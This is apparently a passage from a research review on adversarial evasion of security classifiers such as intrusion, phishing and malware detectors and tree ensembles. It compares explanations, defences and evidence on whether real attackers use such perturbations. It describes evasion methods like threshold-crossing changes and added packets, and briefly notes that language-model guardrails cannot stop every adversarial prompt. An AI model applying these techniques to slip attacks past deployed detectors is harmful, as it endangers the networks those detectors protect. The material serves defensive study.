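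In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to generate, protects classifiers against realistic attacks. They tested classifiers for text, botnet traffic and malware. Depending on the task, training on unrealistic examples either protected a classifier as well as training on realistic ones did or helped only a little.

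Feature-space tests can also understate the danger. A classifier that withstands every change within a budget also withstands every real flow within it, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. A small budget for images ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, whereas a traffic attack only has to keep working, however much its statistics change. The single extra packet in the example cut bytes per second by 49%, far more than most budgets allow.

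Feature-space attacks are therefore useful for finding weak detectors with little effort. Their success rates are a poor estimate of how many real attacks would get through, and can be too high or too low.

### Defences

In the benchmark of Simonetto and colleagues, **adversarial training** made one neural network for botnet traffic much more robust but left another almost defenceless. The tests did not measure false alarms, which can be a serious problem for a NIDS. If a network carries a million harmless flows a day, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 10,000 alerts a day. Zolbayar and colleagues doubt that defences from image research will work well for traffic, partly because those defences assume that perturbations stay within a small limit in a known norm.

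**Ensembles.** Combining several models, or using tree models that have no gradient, protects against some transfer attacks, mainly those prepared against a different kind of model. When Zhang and colleagues made examples against a single neural network, XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees, misclassified only 0.64% of them on one dataset and 3.40% on another. But on traffic from the Mirai botnet, the attack using their mixed substitute succeeded against XGBoost 59% of the time, compared with 7% and 18% for the two earlier attacks based on neural networks. On the same traffic, it also succeeded about 70% of the time against KitNET, an ensemble that learns only what normal traffic looks like. The packet-by-packet attack of You and colleagues evaded random forests 88% to 93% of the time.

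**Filters for adversarial examples.** The MANDA filter was very effective against standard attacks on CICDDoS2019, where it raised one network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 1.3% to 84.2%. With the diffusion-based version of the attack, it lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 82.8%. Kumar and colleagues report that it took 50 minutes to process 2,000 samples, or 1.5 seconds each, which would be far too slow for a busy network. Zolbayar and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, but they have not tested it. It looks for groups of nearly identical flows, since an attacker who is probing the detector may send many of them.

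Zhang and colleagues looked for features that a detector relies on heavily and where a small change alters its output. One example is the total time between packets in their botnet data. All the malicious flows fell into one of 14 equal ranges of this feature, while harmless flows occurred in every range, so a small shift is enough to move a malicious flow out of the suspicious range. A flag that marks urgent data is harder to exploit. Most flows that carry it are malicious, but many malicious flows lack it, so removing the flag doesn't make a flow look harmless.

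As Zhang and colleagues removed fragile features from a detector, their attack succeeded less often, and it barely worked once all of them were gone. This result may exaggerate the benefit of removing them, because the attack is designed to exploit those features, and another attack might exploit the remaining ones. Removing the fragile features also discards information that helps catch attackers who don't try to hide, since detectors trained on those features alone were highly accurate on ordinary traffic.

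Their test also measures how strongly the detector reacts to a feature, not whether an attacker can change it. A better candidate for a robust feature is one the attack depends on, such as the low rate of a slow denial-of-service attack. To judge how far an attacker can change such a feature, researchers would have to alter the packets, send them to a server and see whether the attack still works.

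## Which explanations hold for tables, traffic and tree models

Most explanations of adversarial examples were developed for neural networks that classify images. A flow record has dozens of features, while an image has thousands. Many security classifiers are also ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, hidden layers or random starting weights. An explanation that depends on something these models or their inputs lack cannot account for their adversarial examples.

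### Fewer features, larger budgets

In the linear argument, an attacker shifts the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the perturbation budget, m is the average weight size and n is the number of features. For a flow record with 78 features, the shift is 39 times smaller than for a photograph with 3,072 colour values, given the same budget and average weight. If the weights have size 1/√n, as at the start of training, it is only about 6 times smaller.

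However, perturbation budgets for traffic are usually larger. Suppose each weight has a random sign and size 1/√n. The table compares the largest shift with the typical size of the score.

| Input | Budget, relative to a feature's typical size | Largest shift, relative to the typical score |
|---|---|---|
| photograph, 3,072 features | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| flow, 78 features | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| flow, 78 features | 0.2 | 1.8 |
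| flow, 78 features | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| flow, 42 of 78 features changeable | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used budgets of this size on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features, measured on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 standard deviations roughly doubles a typical feature, and 0.5 multiplies it by five. A convolutional network detected 90.9% of attack flows at 0.2, but 18.7% at 0.5. With random changes of 0.5, it detected 96.7%. These results fit the arithmetic, though a nonlinear network could behave the same way for other reasons.

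In the security benchmark *CARE* (2024), gradient attacks succeeded only 6.2% of the time against logistic regression, compared with over 90% against deep networks. Logistic regression is exactly linear, so it should have been an easy target if linearity were the main cause of adversarial examples. A linear model with few features can evidently be hard to fool, and the deep networks' weakness must have another source.

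One possible explanation is that the classifier relies mostly on a few features. This helps an attacker who can change a few features a lot, but not one who can change every feature only slightly. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) found that a linear digit classifier that concentrated its weight on a few pixels was much easier to fool than one that spread it out. Some tables are also hard to classify without an attack. The loan networks described earlier recognised only about two thirds of the loans that would default, so many records probably lie close to the decision boundary.

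The number of features also affects how well random noise works. In the linear argument, a well-aimed change has √n times the effect of one with random signs. That factor is 55 for the photograph but only 9 for the flow, so noise should cause errors more easily in tables. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compared an attack with random noise on N-BaIoT, a set of traffic from internet-connected devices. At a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct answers and random noise changed 26.1%.

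The geometric theorems also become weaker with fewer features. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, turning half of all inputs into errors requires a change of 4% of a typical input's length with 3,072 features, but 26% with 78.

### Models with thresholds instead of slopes

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees to get its score. The score is flat between thresholds and jumps at them.

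Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one comparison each, and flags a flow if the total is above zero:

- mean packet size of at least 400 bytes: +0.5, otherwise −0.5;
- duration below 3 seconds: +0.4, otherwise −0.4;
- at least 10 packets: +0.6, otherwise −0.6.

A flow with a mean packet size of 402 bytes, a duration of 2 seconds and 5 packets scores 0.3, so the ensemble flags it. If the attacker changes only the mean packet size, lowering it by less than 1% to 399 bytes, the score drops to −0.7 and the flow passes.

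In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed how to find the exact worst-case l-infinity change when each tree makes only one comparison. Their method finds, for each feature separately, the value within the budget that lowers the score most, then adds up the drops. Small changes to many features add up here too, but the score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold instead of changing along a slope.

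In deeper trees, the effect of one feature depends on others, and finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard. Kantchelian and colleagues used an integer-programming solver. Each comparison in a tree becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and constraints keep the comparisons and leaves consistent. The solver searches for the smallest change that reverses the model's prediction, and if it finishes, no smaller adversarial example exists.

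Kantchelian and colleagues compared how easily different models could be fooled on handwritten 2s and 6s. A random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees were the easiest to fool in all four norms tested, although they misclassified just 0.20% and 0.25% of clean digits, about the same as a neural network. The network may look more robust than it is, because the researchers attacked it with a gradient search that can miss small changes. But they also found the exact smallest change that would fool a model built from many linear classifiers, and that model was harder to fool than the trees. They took these results as evidence against the claim that local linearity causes adversarial examples.

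### Why trees put thresholds in bad places

Ordinary tree training chooses the comparison that best separates the training examples, however close they lie to the threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with ten points. A threshold on one feature classifies eight of them correctly, but an attacker who can change the features by a limited amount can push every point across it. A threshold on another feature still classifies seven correctly under any attack within the same limit. Ordinary training picks the first feature, which is fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, over the second, which is robust.

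The same thing happens on MNIST, where over 80% of pixels are exactly black or white. Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary trees often put thresholds very close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change can push a black or white pixel across them. Trees trained for robustness put almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

Chen and colleagues changed the training rule so that it scores each threshold by its estimated worst case under attack. The table gives the average l-infinity change that a black-box attack needed to fool boosted trees, with every feature scaled between 0 and 1.

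| Data | Features | Ordinary trees | Robust trees | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 10 | 0.215 | 0.411 | 96.4% → 97.8% |
| RNA sequences | 8 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 96.5% → 88.0% |
| particle collisions | 28 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 76.0% → 70.9% |
| web spam | 254 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 99.2% → 98.3% |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.072 | 0.373 | 98.0% → 98.0% |

More features did not make these trees easier to fool. Fooling the MNIST model took a change five times as large as fooling the particle-collision model, although the MNIST model had 28 times as many features. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled test of the number of features, but it shows that the number of features is not the dominant factor.

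Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to minimise an upper bound on the loss under attack. On the breast-cancer data, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could make ordinary trees misclassify 81.0% of test records, but could make the robust trees misclassify only 6.6%. Without an attack, both models misclassified 0.7%. The data has only ten features and a much more robust classifier exists, so high-dimensional geometry cannot explain why the ordinary trees failed.

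The broad claim that ordinary training overlooks more robust solutions therefore holds for trees too, but the specific mechanisms proposed for networks are harder to apply. A random forest does not learn by gradient descent, and it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. A tree also cannot split on a feature that never varies in the training data, so it has nothing like the leftover random weights that Melamed studied.

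Robust trees, too, can be vulnerable to some kinds of perturbation. Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble on more than 11 million adversarial digits, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The ensemble became very hard to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool with perturbations that were small in the other three norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earliest trees remained a weak point because training never revised them after it found new adversarial examples.

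### Trees and networks on the same tables

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compares trees, networks and foundation models using CAA, the attack that follows domain constraints. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance, largely on artificial tables. Given labelled rows and a new row, it predicts the new row's label without further training. The table shows, for the class the attacker wants to escape, the percentage of records each model still classified correctly.

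| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| most robust of five networks | 52.6 | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| least robust of five networks | 0.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| random forest | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |

Neither trees nor foundation models are a safe choice here. The forest's result on loans overstates its robustness, because CAA's gradient stage does not work on trees and only its genetic search attacked the forest. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on adversarial examples made for the VIME network, the forest's accuracy fell to 6.5%.

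Attacks that estimate gradients can fail on trees even more completely. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) averaged XGBoost's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On phishing data, the average was 0.98 under ZOO, which estimates slopes by making tiny changes, but 0.36 under Square Attack, which makes random changes. A tiny change usually crosses none of the trees' thresholds, so ZOO measures a slope of zero. A neural network averaged 0.61 under the fast gradient sign method.

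The 0.36 does not describe a practical danger, though, because the altered rows could not come from a real address. According to Rajhans and Khawarev, the phishing features take only two or three values, such as 0 and 1. A change of 0.3 standard deviations is always smaller than one step between these values.

Zaro's result for trees was very different. At a budget of 0.2, the random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.7% of attack flows under the strongest search. An exact solver, run on a sample of flows, proved that the forest would still detect at least 98.8% of them, and XGBoost at least 99.3%, after any allowed change within a budget of 0.5. Yet at a budget of 0.3 on the original CIC-IDS2017, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* fooled XGBoost 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise did.

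Several differences could explain this. Zaro let the attacker change about half of the features, while the other study allowed changes to all 75. Zaro also trained on about 120,000 flows, while the other study used 2,000. Finally, Zaro flagged any flow that scored higher than 99% of harmless flows. If that threshold is low, the attacker must remove nearly all signs of an attack. Zaro suggests that the trees rely largely on features the attacker can't control, such as the server's replies, but did not test this.

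### What foundation models add

Foundation models help distinguish between the explanations because they do not train on the table they classify. Their fragility on loan data therefore cannot come from gradient descent on that data, although it may come from their earlier training.

Adding labelled rows did not reliably help either. When Djilani and colleagues increased the number from 1,000 to 10,000, robustness usually changed little, and TabPFNv2 became less robust on the loan data. Replacing labelled rows with adversarially perturbed ones worked better. On the loan data, it raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing any parameters. As in the image experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, changing only the data was enough to improve robustness.

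*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy use different methods. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it gives a new row the label favoured by a few similar rows. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages its internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row. Applying either rule to the other model's internal representations cuts accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points. Djilani and colleagues, who tested an earlier version of TabICL, found the two models about equally fragile, so their weakness probably does not depend on either method.

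TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL can respond differently to noise. On CIC-IDS2017, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found that TabPFN-2.5 was most clearly vulnerable at a budget of 0.2, where the attack changed its answers 38.0 percentage points more often than noise did. For TabICL, the gap was 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 but only 0.6 at 0.5, because noise alone changed its answers almost as often as the attack. At the larger budget, TabICL's errors are therefore weak evidence that it is vulnerable to adversarial directions in particular.

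### Shortcuts in intrusion datasets

The fragile-pattern view predicts that classifiers will use any signal that improves accuracy, and intrusion datasets contain signals that should not be there. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) lists faults in CIC-IDS2017, including a wrongly implemented flooding attack, incorrect labels and features that may identify individual records. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) adds miscalculated features and wrongly detected protocols to this list. Many of the errors come from the extractor CICFlowMeter. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports similar problems in the later CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and describes corrected versions of both datasets.

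The improved CIC-IDS2017 still has problems. Zaro dropped a further 18% of its flows because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as a flow with a different label. In N-BaIoT, about 41% of rows were duplicates. A classifier can score well by memorising rows that appear in both the training and test data.

Some features are also suspiciously informative. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found seven in CIC-IDS2017 that each gave over 97% accuracy with a single threshold. All seven describe packet sizes, and four describe only the server's replies. In N-BaIoT, one timing feature reached 98.9%.

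Such a shortcut is useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but it is non-robust only if a small change can reverse it. The timestamp that Raj and colleagues' random forest may have relied on is a possible example of a non-robust shortcut. A packet-size feature with a wide gap between the classes would be a robust one. It could still stop working on traffic from another network, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features help to classify new photographs from the same source.

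Zaro's experiments show that a classifier can rely on narrow patterns without being easy to fool with perturbations. When Zaro left one attack family out of training and tested on it, XGBoost detected only 40.2% of the unseen attacks on average, and only 4.2% of password-guessing flows. The same kind of model withstood almost every allowed perturbation of attacks it had trained on.

The transfer of attacks between models is better evidence for shared fragile patterns. On loan data, adversarial examples made for VIME lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, about the same as attacking XGBoost directly. The two models work very differently, so the weakness they share probably comes from the data. But transfer was much weaker on phishing data and intensive-care records, and examples made for the STG network hardly transferred even on loan data.

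Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, examined 10,000 adversarial examples each for the MNIST and web spam datasets. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Searching these frequently changed features first made attacks 7.7 times faster on average. The researchers link this pattern to fragile features, but it could also reflect badly placed thresholds on otherwise robust features. Repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on tabular data would be a more direct test.

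### How many directions the rules close

If attackers exploit directions in which real data never vary, domain constraints should block some of those directions. Each independent equation, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, removes one direction. An inequality, such as a minimum that cannot exceed a mean, limits how far an attacker can move but doesn't remove any directions.

The loan data have 28 features and 9 rules, the phishing data have 63 features and 14 rules, and the intensive-care data have 186 features and 31 rules. Even if every rule were an independent equation, an attacker could still change the inputs in 19, 49 and 155 independent directions, respectively.

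Zaro tested this on traffic by recalculating the dependent features after every step of the attack. Without this correction, the perturbed flows broke each of eight formulas that link CICFlowMeter's features 74% to 93% of the time, averaged over the formulas. At a budget of 0.5, the correction changed the convolutional network's detection rate from 18.7% to 20.7% and a transformer's from 66.7% to 65.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, so the attack did not depend on breaking these formulas.

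A record can obey every formula and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) proposes that attacks on tree models exploit such records. Each record reaches one leaf in every tree, which gives one combination of leaves per record. On a housing dataset with 8 features and 20,600 rows, a model with just eight trees allowed 385,214 combinations, so the training rows can have covered at most about 5% of them.

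Devos and colleagues compared each new record's combination with the nearest one from the training data and flagged large differences. This detected adversarial examples better than the other methods they tried. The result shows that adversarial examples reach unusual combinations, but not that these combinations cause the errors. It also suggests that there are many unfamiliar regions even when the data has few features.

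### The explanations compared

"Tested" means an experiment bears directly on the explanation in that domain, and "inferred" means the judgement rests on arithmetic, the model's design or indirect evidence.

| Explanation | Images | Tables and traffic | Tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| many tiny changes add up | tested: partly supported | inferred: weaker, but larger budgets compensate | tested: linearity is unnecessary; jumps can add up |
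| high-dimensional geometry | tested: explains little of the weakness | inferred: weaker still | tested: trees fail with only ten features |
| fragile patterns in the data | tested: well supported | inferred: transfer on loans fits, shortcuts are ambiguous | inferred: attacks reuse a few features |
| training overlooks robust solutions | tested: supported | tested: adversarial training often helps | tested: supported, without gradient descent |
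| directions absent from real data | tested: part of the cause | tested: enforcing eight formulas changed little | inferred: unseen combinations of leaves |
| overlapping features in hidden layers | tested: mainly in small models | untested | inferred: cannot apply |

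## Whether attackers of deployed security classifiers use such perturbations

Laboratory attacks fool many security classifiers, but this does not show that criminals use them. Some researchers consider computed perturbations a minor threat, because attackers cannot see the model and have easier ways to evade it. Others reply that the weakness still matters, because attackers adapt and adversarial examples often transfer between models.

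### Three cases from industry

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known case for the first position. The team included employees of security companies and of Meta. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or from anyone computing gradients.

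Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector, which was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. When they looked closely at a small part of the remaining pages, they found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages.

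This sample could easily miss successful attacks, because it contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A good adversarial example can make a model confident in the wrong answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits, and a page that did this would not have reached the experts. The experts also can't tell from a page how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this second point, writing that attackers may compute gradients even though no one can prove it yet.

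The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and don't necessarily use machine learning. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only a small share of malicious actions get through, and those take a lot of effort.

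The third case was a public contest from 2021, in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts, which researchers usually use to measure an attacker's effort, therefore leave out the time people spend on an attack.

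Few researchers had measured that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none accounted for human effort.

### What an attacker on a network can see

The argument about access is strongest for a NIDS, because it sends its alerts to the defenders. With many phishing detectors, an outsider can submit a web page and see whether a browser blocks it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that gradient attacks are useful for research but not very practical against real networks, and that the most practical option is to change traffic blindly, without any knowledge of the detector.

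elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft they revised in March 2026, reviewed attacks published since 2022. They singled out three as the most practical and found a serious obstacle for each. One attack assumed that the attacker holds half of the detector's training data. Another inferred the detector's behaviour from indirect signs, such as response times, which also vary with the load on the network. The third used blind changes, which can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

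### Why the weakness may still matter

An attacker doesn't need a gradient to find an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers lack gradients by assuming they would run much the same search, but try random changes and keep the best. The gradient mainly saves effort by showing which changes matter most.

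The contest supports this reply because it shows that people who know a subject well can fool a detector in a few hundred attempts, without seeing inside it or doing any optimisation. The evidence from the phishing pages that the commercial detector had trouble classifying also supports it. If decades-old tricks still work, criminals have no reason to try anything harder, so the lack of gradient attacks may reflect how vulnerable detectors are to simpler ones. Attackers would have a reason to use better tools if detectors resisted the old tricks.

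Attackers have also adapted to learned filters before. Some spammers perturbed their messages by adding random words to fool a classifier, though they did not calculate which words to add. The filters that Lowd and Meek tested had learned to treat such words as a sign of spam.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an adversarial perturbation. Attackers have fooled models with small, deliberate changes for at least 20 years, but there is almost no public evidence that they have used computed perturbations.

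### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with everyday phishing and malware. The study does not report how many organisations had experienced an attack.

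Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, did ask about this. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions suggest that few of these cases involved adversarial examples:

| What the practitioner described | Number |
|---|---|
| altered inputs (evasion) | 3 |
| tampering with training data (poisoning) | 2 |
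| data breach | 6 |
| other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the three evasion cases concerned job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In answer to a later question, another participant described a manual black-box attack, in which users tried different comments to learn what triggered an abuse filter and then shared what they found.

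The survey includes only attacks that someone noticed, and a successful evasion often looks like an ordinary classification error. It also covered all kinds of machine learning, and only 15 participants worked in IT security. Those 15 rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the other participants did.

In a larger survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) instead examined the opportunity for attacks, asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. The conditions for a white-box attack held in 4.1% of cases, and those for a black-box attack in 34.6%. Another 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on guesswork or on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

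The number of queries allowed tended to be very small or unlimited:

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| none | 36.5% |
| fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| unlimited | about 15.5% |
| no answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared 11 papers on black-box attacks, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. By these figures, an attack that takes 1,000 queries would be possible on roughly a quarter of the systems. That share is large enough to matter, but most published attacks assume more access than most attackers would have. Practitioners could report only the routes they knew about, so more systems may be exposed.

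Collections of incidents are also small. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many happened because somebody neglected established security or privacy practices. Published reports tend to leave out details about the company and its system, which makes the attackers' motives hard to study.

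### Perturbations compared with ordinary change

Classifiers also fail when nobody perturbs their inputs. Software updates, changes in users' habits and new kinds of attack make the data a classifier receives drift away from its training data, which researchers call concept drift. In the phishing case, concept drift accounted for far more of the uncertain pages than any recognisable trick did.

In Zaro's experiments on traffic, XGBoost withstood almost every allowed perturbation of familiar attacks but missed most attacks from families left out of its training. By this rough comparison, new attacks were a much bigger problem for XGBoost than perturbed old ones. Perturbations may be the bigger problem for other models, such as Zaro's convolutional network, which missed most attacks under the largest perturbations.

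*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured both kinds of loss on Android applications from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on applications from one year and tested them on applications from later years, with and without perturbations. They created the perturbations using a separate linear model, then used them against the seven classifiers. The perturbations changed only the applications' features, not the applications.

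Accuracy fell on both clean and perturbed applications as the time between training and testing grew. Some of the fall under attack would have happened anyway, because an outdated classifier gets more clean applications wrong. A rising attack success rate is better evidence that age makes a classifier easier to fool, but the rate rose only in some settings, mainly with the fast gradient sign method and with features such as the permissions an application requests. Retraining each year on all earlier data recovered only part of the lost robustness.

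*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024) also altered real packets, using several years of traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers. It simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, including whether it is out of date. The researchers tested 48 detectors in two comparisons, one spanning 8 days and the other 4 years. When traffic had changed since the detectors were trained, they caught less of the altered traffic than of the same traffic unaltered. But some alterations made the traffic easier to detect, much as random words once did for spam. An attacker without feedback can't know in advance which will happen.

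Retraining a detector to keep up with drift may also hinder attackers. elShehaby and Matrawy retrained two neural networks and a linear support vector machine every day on a random mix of old and new traffic, with no adversarial examples in it. Perturbations made with full knowledge of the current model greatly reduced accuracy, most of all for the support vector machine. After one day's retraining, perturbations based on the previous day's model lost most of their effect, and all three detectors returned to above 90% accuracy. A second day of retraining made little further difference.

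The result is encouraging for defenders, but the test covered only three days and an attacker who did not adapt. A criminal could train a substitute model on recent traffic, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and look for perturbations that fool many models at once. These should be more likely to keep working after retraining than perturbations fitted to a single day's model.

The two kinds of loss are also hard to separate completely. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial. A phishing page unlike anything in the training data may be new by chance or by its maker's design. Either way, the detector needs fresh data, and a defence that covers only small perturbations of old attacks would not help.

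### Official guidance

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, argued that organisations should monitor and update AI systems continuously instead of securing them once. It based this on a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (rules that keep a language model from producing forbidden content) can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev stresses that human language offers almost limitless ways to disguise a request.

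The proof does not carry over directly to a classifier that reads a fixed list of features. For such a model, it is sometimes possible to prove that no change within a stated budget will succeed, as Zaro did for tree ensembles on a sample of flows. But a real attacker can go beyond the budget, so the practical advice still applies. NIST recommends three things:

- teams that look constantly for new attacks before real attackers find them;
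- continuous updates against the attacks they discover;
- plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

For an intrusion detector, the second would include retraining on recent traffic, which the drift studies also support. But an attacker who can influence that traffic may be able to poison the training data.

Vassilev says the goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford, which is close to the economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues. Whether attackers can afford an attack depends on the tools available. Attacks in the 2021 contest mainly required time from people who understood phishing. If AI agents can do some of that work, evidence from 2021 and 2022 will overstate what an attack costs today.

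Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves more room for judgement, since it calls for technical measures against threats including evasion "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial because outsiders can query some systems without limit but cannot reach others at all.
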